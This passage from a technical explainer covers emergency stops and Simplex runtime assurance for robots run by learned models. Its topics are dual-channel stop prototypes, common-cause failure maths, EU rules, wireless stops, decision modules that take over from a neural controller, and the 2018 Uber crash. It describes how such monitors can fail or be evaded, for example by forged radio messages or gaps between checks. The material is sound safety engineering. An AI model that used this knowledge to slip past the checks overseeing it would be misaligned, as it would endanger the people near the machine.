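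Every 5 milliseconds, each channel sends the other a 32-bit message with a sequence number, status flags, a checksum and a pattern that changes in a known order. The receiving channel recomputes the checksum, checks that the sequence has advanced and compares the status with its own. If the statuses disagree for 30 milliseconds, or if no valid message arrives for that long, the receiving channel enters its fault state.

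Each channel also tests itself. It keeps two copies of its safety-critical variables in separate memories and compares them every millisecond. Barr found no such protection for the Camry's commanded throttle angle. Each channel also checks its stored program for changes and tests its processor's registers, timer and interrupt controller.

Both channels have a watchdog with a timeout of 50 milliseconds. Channel A's is a hardware timer that resets the processor. Channel B's is software that counts inside a timer interrupt. The main program has to clear the count, so the watchdog catches a hung main program. Toyota's software, by contrast, reset its watchdog inside a timer interrupt. If channel B's interrupts stop, the count stops too and the watchdog never expires, though channel A would still detect that channel B's messages had stopped. Wen and Tan write that a production version would need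 an independent hardware watchdog for channel B.

For the fault tests, they unplugged each of channel B's two inputs in turn, then used software commands to make channel B report itself unhealthy in two ways. Channel A detected all four faults and went into its fault state, and channel B did the same when the tests were repeated on channel A. The unplugged inputs are better evidence that the prototype can detect real faults, because most of the software commands set a fault flag directly. Those commands confirm that the prototype reacts to a fault it has detected, but not that its self-tests would detect a real one.

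#### How much the diagnosis covers

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that a system's own checks detect. Wen and Tan did not measure it. They matched each check to a table in ISO 13849-1 that gives typical percentages, then averaged the results for input, logic and output:

| | Input | Logic | Output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 99% | 90% | 99% | 96% |
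| Channel B | 99% | 80% | 99% | 93% |

Both averages fall in the medium range of 90% to 99%, as required for the thesis's PL d claim. Channel B's logic alone falls below that range because its processor self-test is credited with only 60%, and nobody has independently assessed that test.

The 99% figure for the output is hard to accept. The prototype's outputs drive indicator lamps, and it has no final stage that combines the two channels and cuts a vehicle's drive. The channels compare their decisions but don't check whether an output pin carries the right signal, so they would not detect a failed output driver. Without any credit for the output, the averages fall to 63% for channel A and just under 60% for channel B.

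The missing final stage would also have to permit motion only while both channels actively signal that they are healthy and that nobody has requested a stop. It could not rely on the stop signal alone, because a channel turns that signal on after a button press but off in the fault state, as in normal running. Only a separate health signal distinguishes a fault from normal running. A chip that has lost power presumably sends no stop signal either.

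For common-cause failures, ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist with a minimum score of 65. Wen and Tan give their design 80, including 20 points for using different processors and 15 for separation. But 25 of the points are for protection against electromagnetic interference, protection they plan for a later product and have not tested. Without those points, the design scores 55 and does not meet the minimum.

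Wen and Tan acknowledge most of these limits and add that they ran the prototype only for limited periods at room conditions, without vibration or temperature tests. The thesis is good evidence that two different processors on one chip can supervise each other, but it doesn't establish that a complete emergency stop on that chip would reach PL d.

### What a second channel is worth

The value of a second channel depends mostly on how many failures the channels share. Suppose each channel has a dangerous failure rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 114 years. This is close to the 100-year maximum that ISO 13849-1 lets a designer claim for a single channel. The circuit has no automatic fault detection, but a technician tests both channels once a year (a test interval T of 8,760 hours) and repairs any fault.

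The common-cause share β is the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures whose cause also disables the other channel. A voltage surge, a flooded cabinet, or an error in a program that both channels run can disable them both.

The remaining failures, a fraction of 1 − β, affect one channel at a time. They disable the stop only if both channels fail between two tests. On average, half the test interval has passed since the last test, so the probability that a given channel has already failed is about (1 − β)λT/2. The other channel fails at a rate of (1 − β)λ. Either channel can fail first, which doubles the product of these two terms and gives (1 − β)²λ²T. A common cause disables both channels at once and adds βλ:

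rate of losing the stop ≈ (1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

| β | Separate failures, per hour | Common causes, per hour | Total, per hour | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 114 times |
| 2% | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 35 times |
| 10% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 times |
| 100% | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | none |

Even at a β of 2%, common causes account for most of the total, so more frequent testing has a limited effect. At a β of 10%, testing monthly instead of yearly lowers the total only from 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Moving the second cable to a different duct or using a different type of processor could lower it more, because such changes reduce β. Engineers can rarely measure β for a new design, so ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist.

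Suppose a designer connects both wire loops to the computer running the packing arm's VLA and uses the model's output to trigger STO. The contacts and wires are still redundant, but any failure of the model disables both channels. For that part of the circuit, β is 100%, so the second channel adds no protection against model failures.

The model is also likely to fail far more often than a relay. If its process hangs once a month, the rate is about 1.4 × 10⁻³ per hour, more than a thousand times the rate assumed for one channel. Running two copies of the model on separate computers would help with hangs, but both would misinterpret the same image in the same way, so comparing their outputs wouldn't reveal the error. Wen and Tan note that the cross-check in their design likewise can't detect a fault that affects both channels identically.

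### Which rules require independence

Several standards and two European laws apply to the packing arm's stop. All of them require a way to stop the machine, but they differ in how independent the stop must be from the software that drives the arm.

| Rule | What it requires of the stop | Independence from the driving software |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60204-1 (2016, amended 2021) | Category 0 or 1; a reset that doesn't restart the machine | The stop overrides all other functions, but safety-rated electronics may carry it out |
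| ISO 13850 (2015) | One human action, available at all times | The stop overrides all other functions; no particular hardware |
| ISO 13849-1 (2023) | A performance level that matches the risk | Explicit where functions share hardware |
| ISO 10218-1 (2025) | Emergency, protective and normal stops | Through ISO 13849-1 and ISO 13850, to which it refers |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | An emergency stop, unless it would not reduce the risk | A control system fault must not create a hazard or prevent a stop after the command |
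| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A stop button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk AI system to a safe halt | None |

The clearest requirement is in ISO 13849-1. According to Wen and Tan's summary, when safety functions share hardware with other functions, the designer must show that the other functions can't block or delay the stop, in normal operation or after a fault. A red button that only sends a message to the VLA's computer would not meet this requirement unless the designer could show that the model never delays the message, so in practice the designer would build a separate path for the stop signal.

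The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1 allowed only hard-wired electromechanical parts in a category 0 emergency stop and ruled out any dependence on electronic logic or a communications network. Later editions dropped this ban, which allowed the use of safety controllers and STO. The change was reasonable, since good electronics can test themselves far more often than a person can press a button. But an inspector could check the old rule by looking at the wiring, while checking the new one depends on calculations and assumptions like those in the Chalmers thesis.

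The normal stop in ISO 10218-1 is for routine use, such as at the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, it should halt the robot safely, for example without dropping its load, and is meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop for everyday purposes. The packing arm could finish lowering a carton before it stops. ISO lists the normal stop in a separate clause from the emergency and protective stops.

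Standards are voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows one that the EU has officially listed, its machine is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The EU listed both parts of the 2025 robot standard on 7 September 2026 under the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces in January. A separate draft, ISO 25785-1, deals with industrial robots that fall over without power.

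#### The AI Act and machinery

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it. A button in a software interface could satisfy that wording even if the button depends on the software it is meant to stop. The article covers systems that screen job applicants as well as systems that move machinery, so it would make little sense for it to require separate wiring.

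Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery to a part of the Act's annex that is exempt from most of the Act's requirements. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems in areas such as employment from 2 December 2027, and to those in products that remain directly under the Act from 2 August 2028.

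EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says this reorganises manufacturers' obligations rather than removing them, but cautions that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The Commission could copy Article 14's wording, but it would do better to state that a stop must work when the AI system fails, as the Machinery Regulation's general rules on control systems already imply.

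Even then, the new requirements may not cover every learned controller. Under the amended AI Act, a "safety component" includes any component whose failure endangers people, so a VLA that only moves the arm could count as one. But the Act treats an AI system as high-risk on this ground only if an outside body must also assess the product. A robot whose safety functions are all conventional may not need that assessment, and its emergency stop would then fall under the ordinary machinery rules.

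### Wireless and networked stops

A mobile robot's stop button needs a radio link because the robot can't trail a cable across a warehouse, as a fixed arm's button can use. A radio link has no steady current whose interruption could signal a stop, so the transmitter has to keep sending messages that permit motion, and the robot stops when they cease. If the button transmitted only when someone pressed it, a flat battery or a blocked antenna would disable it without warning. ISO's robot standard refers to IEC 62745, the standard for wireless control of machinery, for the details.

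This design makes a lost connection safe, but it also makes every long enough interruption stop the machine. The message rate and timeout from Wen and Tan's prototype can illustrate the cost, although their link runs inside a chip and is far more reliable than radio. A message every 5 milliseconds and a timeout of 30 mean that six lost messages in a row cause a stop. Suppose that each message has the same probability of being lost, regardless of what happened to the one before:

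| Messages lost | Timeout 30 ms (six in a row) | Timeout 60 ms (twelve in a row) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | One false stop in about 160 years | Practically never |
| 10% | One false stop in about 1.5 hours | One false stop in about 180 years |

On these assumptions the longer timeout looks better, because it adds only 30 milliseconds of detection time, in which an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 15 millimetres. But real radio losses come in bursts. If a forklift blocks the signal for 200 milliseconds, the machine stops with either timeout, and a timeout long enough to outlast the blockage would let the arm travel more than 100 millimetres before it began to brake. Designers can add a second radio channel, move the antennas, or make the robot slow down after a few lost messages and stop only after more. Frequent false stops are also a safety problem, because they tempt people to bypass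 the device. Posch gives several examples of workers who bypassed safeguards that were working properly.

The receiver also has to reject old messages, because a simple timeout never expires if a faulty network device keeps repeating the last message that permitted motion. Wen and Tan's sequence numbers and changing patterns protect against this, and their checksum catches accidental corruption. An attacker who jams the link can only stop the machine, but one who calculates a valid checksum could forge permission to move and keep the machine running after someone has pressed the button. A stop that uses a shared network therefore also needs authentication. Wen and Tan cite research showing that the standard data network in vehicles lacks strong protection against forged and replayed messages.

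A portable button that is switched off or paired with another robot looks the same as a working one, so someone may waste seconds pressing it. An indicator light that shows an active connection helps, as does keeping unused transmitters out of sight. On a robot large enough to injure someone, a wired button on the body is still a useful backup if a person can reach it safely while the robot is moving.

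## The Simplex architecture and the switch to a simple controller

An emergency stop button works only if a person notices the danger and reaches the button in time. The Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance, automatically checks many times a second whether to intervene. It combines a complex controller, which does the machine's work, with a simple controller that can do little more than keep the machine safe. A decision module selects which one controls the motors.

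Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex in the 1990s to make software upgrades less risky. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory manager who refused a better production process because the last change to the control program had stopped the plant and cost thousands of dollars. Simplex addresses this problem by combining programs that behave differently but meet the same safety requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin can both keep airline passengers alive. Running the program on several computers that vote on each output doesn't solve the problem. If a minority of the computers get the new version, the others outvote them, and if a majority get it, a bug in it can bring down the whole system.

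The team demonstrated the idea with an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. Spectators could rewrite the control program while it was running and insert any bugs. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. A learned controller is much like a spectator's program, because it may work very well but nobody has verified it.

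### The recoverable set and the switching rule

The recoverable set contains all the states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. A machine can be outside this set before anything has gone visibly wrong. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) gives the example of a car 3 metres from a wall, driving toward it at 3 metres per second. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but if its brakes need more than 3 metres to stop it, the crash is already unavoidable.

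The decision module accepts a command from the complex controller only if every state that the command can lead to by the next check lies in the recoverable set. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. If the machine started in the recoverable set, the earlier checks have kept it there, so the simple controller can still keep it safe and within the set.

This argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so engineers don't have to verify it, even if it is a network with billions of parameters. They must verify the simple controller, the boundary of the recoverable set, the decision module and the sensors it reads. They must also make sure that the complex controller has no other route to the motors and can't take the processor time the decision module needs. Sha and colleagues suggest either counting the processor time each program uses or giving the safety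 software a higher priority.

### A robot driving at a wall

Suppose that a robot is driving straight at a wall at speed v, and that its simple controller only brakes, with a deceleration of b. Braking takes v²/(2b), so the robot is in the recoverable set if the wall is at least that far away. The decision module checks every T seconds. Between two checks, the complex controller can accelerate the robot by at most a. In the worst case, the robot travels vT + ½aT² before the next check and is then moving at v + aT, and it still has to be able to stop. The complex controller may therefore continue only if:

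distance ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

With v = 1 m/s, a = 1 m/s², T = 0.1 s and b = 2 m/s², the robot travels up to 0.105 metres before the next check and then needs 0.3025 metres to brake, which gives a limit of 0.41 metres. If it braked immediately, it would need only 0.25 metres. A longer time between checks enlarges the limit quickly:

| Time between checks | Distance before the next check | Braking distance after it | Limit |
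|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 0.02 m | 0.26 m | 0.28 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.11 m | 0.30 m | 0.41 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.63 m | 0.56 m | 1.19 m |
| 1 s | 1.50 m | 1.00 m | 2.50 m |

If a VLA outputs action chunks that each last one second, and the decision module checks only when a new chunk arrives, the robot has to stay 2.5 metres from the wall. The module should instead keep checking while the robot carries out the chunk.

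The limit is smaller if the module calculates it from the actual next command instead of the worst possible one. For a command that holds the speed constant, a is zero and the limit falls from 0.41 to 0.35 metres. The formula also assumes that the brakes act immediately and that the distance reading is current. If the brakes take 50 milliseconds to respond at 1.1 metres per second, the limit rises from 0.41 to 0.46 metres. A distance reading that is 100 milliseconds old adds another 0.1 metres, because the robot has moved that much closer since the sensor took it.

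### When no command arrives

The decision module treats a missing or late command as a failed check, so it also serves as a deadline watchdog. The switching rule already leaves enough distance to stop in this case. Suppose the model hangs just after a check at the limit of 0.41 metres, and its last command was full acceleration. At the next check, the robot is 0.30 metres from the wall and moving at 1.1 metres per second. The module finds no new command and applies the brakes, and the robot stops just before the wall.

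An engineer might want to tolerate one missing command to avoid false alarms. The robot could then go 0.2 seconds without a valid command, so T must be 0.2 in the formula and the limit becomes 0.58 metres. Engineers can use this calculation to see the drawback of a longer timeout before changing it.

The decision module can hang too, so it needs a hardware watchdog that applies the brakes independently. The robot still needs an emergency stop for dangers that the module's rule doesn't cover.

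### Black-Box Simplex

The robot's simple controller is easy to verify because it only brakes. For other machines, the simple controller may be the hardest part to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers can calculate a suitable controller directly if the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear, but have no direct method otherwise. The paper's version of Simplex therefore allows the simple controller to be unverified, or even wrong.

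At each step, the complex controller proposes one command, and the backup controller adds a sequence of commands that should bring the machine to safety. The decision module simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if the machine stays within its safety limits at every step and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever. The machine then executes the first command, and the module stores the rest. If the next sequence is unsafe, arrives late or takes too long to check, the machine follows the stored one. The robot at the wall would always have a stored sequence that brakes it to a standstill and keeps it there.

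Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected every new sequence would satisfy this theorem, but the complex controller's commands would never be used. A second theorem gives conditions under which the complex controller always stays in control. Each of its commands must allow a safe sequence to follow, the backup controller must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept it.

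#### Robots crossing a circle

In the first of two simulated studies, robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each had to reach the opposite side. Two robots counted as colliding if they came within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers used model-predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best movements for the next few steps. The researchers cut these calculations short to make the controllers produce unsafe commands.

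With seven robots, the backup controller proposed crossing paths at step 11. The decision module rejected the proposal and steered the robots safely with the stored sequence. With twelve robots, it rejected ten proposals and handed control back after each one. All twelve robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. In a separate test with seven robots, the module calculated every position the robots might reach given errors in the sensors or motion model. This took about 2 milliseconds or less on a laptop, well within the 300 milliseconds between steps.

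#### F-16 aircraft

The second study simulated F-16 aircraft that started on a circle and flew toward its centre. The complex controller sent each aircraft straight to the other side. The backup controller used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original tables took up hundreds of gigabytes. Most analysis of ACAS Xu had covered only two aircraft at a time. Its commands also rely on the aircraft starting to turn immediately, but an F-16 has to roll first. The decision module required a separation of at least 1,500 feet, about 460 metres.

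| Aircraft | Circle diameter | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft safe but sent them on long detours. Black-Box Simplex changed the direct routes only as much as the 1,500-foot limit required. With 15 aircraft, the traffic formed roughly a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

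These results support the theorem, but they depend on the simulation being accurate. The F-16 study checked each sequence without allowing for errors in the model, and the 15 aircraft stayed only half a foot above the limit. The simulation may also be too slow. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so looking a minute ahead for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but decisions in the study were only two seconds apart. The stored sequence would keep the aircraft safe in the meantime, but the complex controller would rarely be in control. A practical version would need faster code or many processors running in parallel.

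### Isolating the learned software

The decision module can't protect the machine if a fault in the complex controller also crashes the module. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the controllers on dedicated hardware. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) isolate the two sides on a single chip, because small robots may not have the space or power for a second computer.

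Their design uses a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it between virtual machines. One virtual machine, the "rich domain", runs the neural network under Linux, and another, the "safe domain", runs the simple controller and the decision module, which the researchers call a safety monitor. Only the safe domain can drive the motors, so the network's commands must pass through it. The hypervisor gives each domain its own processor cores and memory. It also divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth, which limits how much a busy network can slow the monitor.

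#### The pendulum

The first test used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole at its end. A network with 769 parameters balanced the pole, with a conventional controller as backup. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked whether a new command had arrived from Linux and calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the arm and pole. The index is zero at perfect balance, and any state with an index below 1 should be recoverable. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it toward instability. The monitor then switched to the conventional controller, which brought the pole back.

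In 10,000 measurements, the round trip from the safe domain to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The control period was 4 milliseconds, so the slowest result arrived 24 microseconds before the period ended. The check for new commands is necessary because timing varies this much even for a tiny network.

The monitor applies only part of the switching rule. It checks whether the pendulum is recoverable now, but not whether it will still be recoverable at the next check. For the robot at the wall, the equivalent would be a limit of 0.25 metres instead of 0.41. If the robot passed a check at 0.26 metres and then accelerated, it would hit the wall at nearly 0.8 metres per second. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting whether the pendulum will be recoverable at the next check. They left this prediction out because the system had little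 computing time to spare and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments. Omitting the prediction is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but not for a machine that can injure someone.

#### The rover

In the second test, a rover had to drive about 20 metres along a corridor with two bends. A network steered it using distances from a LiDAR, a laser scanner. The monitor also used the LiDAR but not the camera, which was used only to recognise a code at the end of the corridor. The monitor defined three zones around the rover. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second if there was an obstacle in the outer zone, and to 1 metre per second if there was one in the middle zone. If there was an obstacle in the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop.

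The researchers sent the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within the LiDAR's 100-millisecond period. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's output, so it could command 2 metres per second. The rover began to weave and the zones limited its speed several times, but it reached the end without a safety stop.

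The rover is closer to a practical robot than the pendulum, but the published results show individual runs and don't establish how often the monitor would fail. The hypervisor reduces the share of software failures that disable both domains. However, the domains share a chip and a power supply, and a power failure or an error in the hypervisor itself could still disable both.

### Switching back

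Once the danger has passed, the complex controller should usually get control back. If the decision module uses the same limit for switching in both directions, control may keep passing back and forth. Suppose the robot is 0.40 metres from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second, just under the limit of 0.41 metres for that speed. The simple controller brakes for one period, leaving the robot 0.31 metres away and moving at 0.8 metres per second. The limit at that speed is 0.29 metres, so the complex controller takes over and accelerates. The next check fails, and the robot brakes again.

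The robot stays safe throughout because each check still applies the full rule, but the jerks wear out the drive and could dislodge a load. Nesti and colleagues warn that in other machines, alternating between two controllers can itself cause instability.

The usual solution is hysteresis, or a stricter limit for switching back than for taking over. If the robot's module returns control only when the distance is at least twice the limit, the robot brakes continuously until it has slowed to 0.2 metres per second. The pendulum's monitor takes over when the instability index reaches 1 and returns control only when it falls below 0.1. The rover can leave its speed-limiting zones on its own, but after a full stop it waits for a person. Waiting for a person is sensible when a stop may mean that the network has misunderstood the scene and would make the same mistake again.

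The complex controller also has to be ready before it resumes control. For software upgrades, Sha and colleagues run the new program on live data while the old one stays in control, and switch only after the new program's output has settled. A vision-language-action model (VLA) should likewise discard any action chunk it produced before the takeover and start from a new image, because the robot is no longer where the old chunk assumed it would be.

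A variant called Neural Simplex uses takeovers to retrain the learned controller during operation, which may make later takeovers less frequent. Mehmood and colleagues point out that designs of this kind still require a simple controller that engineers have verified in advance. The Simplex argument still holds after retraining because it never relied on the learned controller, although changing a controller while it is in use would invalidate most kinds of testing.

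### Wrong information about the world

A decision module that receives a wrong distance can apply the rule correctly and still let the robot hit the wall. Crenshaw writes that the early Simplex pendulum could not have coped with a faulty sensor. In her own laboratory, model cars sometimes collided, and the camera system that located them was unreliable. She rebuilt the camera system using Simplex. The new version located the cars correctly at least 99% of the time and also reported a confidence level, so other software could stop a car whose position was uncertain. The confidence reports matter as much as the accuracy, because a system that takes ten readings a second with a 1% error rate still produces a wrong reading every ten seconds on average.

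*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that builds on discussions at Shonan Seminar No. 235, proposes separating a large learned model's capability from its authority over a robot. The model could suggest any action, but it would control the robot only while a monitor confirmed that the conditions for safe operation still held. The monitor would use a symbolic world model, which explicitly describes the objects around the robot and their relationships, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each entry. As uncertainty grew, the monitor would tighten its limits and eventually switch to a verified simple controller.

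This could work well when the perception software detects its own uncertainty. But if it misses a pedestrian completely, there may be no entry to mark as uncertain. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can be formally correct about a world model that is wrong, and they list consistency between sensors as an open research question. Their design also lets foundation models help build the world model, so the controller and the monitor could share a blind spot. The rover's monitor is less exposed to this problem because it needs only the distance to the nearest obstacle, whatever that obstacle is. A learned failure detector could give the monitor another trigger for switching.

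The module's information about the machine itself can also be wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine responds, so a Simplex design that suited the healthy machine may no longer work. If worn brakes halve the robot's deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, the correct limit rises from 0.41 to 0.71 metres, and a robot still using the old limit could hit the wall at almost 0.8 metres per second. Wang and colleagues propose a modified architecture for software and physical failures that occur together. A simpler precaution is to calculate the limit for worn brakes from the start and test the brakes regularly.

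Recovery can also take too long. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing methods for designing backup controllers for setting no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course. The robot at the wall needs 0.55 seconds to brake from 1.1 metres per second. If a forklift will cross its path in 0.4 seconds, the robot can't stop in time, even if it has enough room to stop before the wall. The designer has to include only states from which the robot can reach safety in time in the recoverable set.

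### Machines without a simple safe action

Crenshaw calls Simplex useless for problems that engineers can't divide into a minimal set of features and desirable extras. A car can give up speed and comfort and still brake. The minimal task is much less clear for an arm that is holding a pan of hot oil or helping a person out of bed. Freezing may be dangerous, and setting the pan or the person down safely may require nearly all the skill of the learned model.

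Black-Box Simplex removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance, but the decision module still has to predict what each sequence will do, and the sequence has to end in a state that is safe indefinitely. Both requirements are difficult to meet when the outcome depends on friction, the weight of an unfamiliar object or how a person will move. Zheng and colleagues suggest simple behaviours such as emergency braking, collision avoidance, hovering or operation at restricted speed. These suit vehicles and drones, but they don't specify what an arm should do with the object in its gripper.

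Simplex can still provide a narrower guarantee for an arm. The calculation for the robot at the wall also works for a gripper approaching a worker's hand, if the designer allows for the hand's own movement. The decision module could then prevent the moving arm from striking the worker, though the arm might still drop its load. That would cover the more serious danger for the packing arm, which mostly handles cartons, but it would not be enough for a robot that carries hot liquids or lifts people.

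### Needless takeovers

Each allowance for sensor errors, slow brakes or unexpected acceleration makes the limit larger, and a large limit can prevent the machine from doing its job. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They justified this by noting that the network normally drives at no more than 1 metre per second. But the protection at the sides then depends partly on the network's behaviour, which Simplex is supposed to avoid. A speed limit enforced by the safe domain would give the same benefit without that dependence.

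Like false emergency stops, needless takeovers tempt people to disable the protection, as Uber did with the emergency brake on its 2018 test car. Zheng and colleagues propose testing the machine near its safety limits to find out when the monitor should intervene. They stress that the resulting thresholds are based on test evidence and are not formal guarantees. Testing is therefore a good way to decide when to slow down or alert someone early, but the final limit should come from a calculation like the one for the wall.

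They also propose shielding, in which the monitor changes an unsafe command instead of handing over control completely. If the robot is 0.38 metres from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second, a command to accelerate fails the check, but a command to hold the speed passes. A shield would replace the first command with the second, and the robot would continue smoothly for another period instead of braking hard. Shielding works only while the complex controller is sending commands, so the simple controller still has to take over if the model hangs.

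## Uber's 2018 test car and its disabled emergency brake

A Simplex design needs a simple controller that can take over at any moment. In 2018 Uber was testing self-driving software in Volvo XC90s. The cars had a factory-installed automatic emergency brake that could have served as that controller, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

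### From detection to impact

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software assumes is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
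| 2.6 | 45 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle again, now fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
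| 0.02 | 39 | The operator starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. Some early news reports give different details because they relied on preliminary findings. Fortune (2018), for example, reported that the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and had no alert for the operator.

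The sensors worked throughout, and the system reported no faults. The error was in how the software predicted movement. It combined an object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it treated Herzberg as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane to stay there. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it had no goal for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. A watchdog timer would not have helped, because the software produced its wrong predictions on time.

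### The one-second delay

Uber's software classified a situation as an emergency when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then held back the braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During this delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during the same second, but the software gave no alert when it began.

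If the danger remained after the one-second delay, the software braked up to its limits, but only when this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. But if stopping for a stationary obstacle requires braking at more than 7 m/s² before the delay, it requires even harder braking afterwards. In Tempe, the recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, so it had to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. According to police tests, it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. When the delay ended, less than 4 metres remained. The Simplex switching rule instead hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident.

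The delay wasn't the only problem. The following estimates assume that braking began from zero when the software recognised the emergency:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits at the time: up to 7 m/s², building up by 5 m/s² per second | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up by 20 m/s² per second | 23 mph |
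| 9 m/s² at once | The car stops less than 2 metres short |

Real brakes need a moment to reach full force, so the last row is slightly optimistic. Removing the delay without changing the limits would have made little difference, because the braking would have built up too slowly.

### What Volvo's brake might have done

Volvo's City Safety system warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that City Safety could not run alongside Uber's software for two reasons. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, so they were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two systems. Fortune had reported a third explanation from Uber, that switching off the brake reduced the potential for erratic behaviour.

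After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

These results depend on Volvo's favourable assumptions that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety's pedestrian function was meant for speeds up to 43 miles per hour, and 1.4 seconds before impact the car was travelling slightly faster than that. The NTSB also gives the largest speed reduction for a pedestrian as 28 miles per hour, which is hard to reconcile with impact speeds below 10 miles per hour.

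Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 of the same model year at the crash speed toward a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Together with the simulations, this makes it likely that a standard Volvo would have either missed Herzberg or hit her much more slowly. But a standard Volvo doesn't carry Uber's radars, so neither the test nor the simulations show how City Safety would have performed with those radars transmitting on its frequencies. The shared frequencies were one of the reasons for switching City Safety off.

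### Two controllers and one set of brakes

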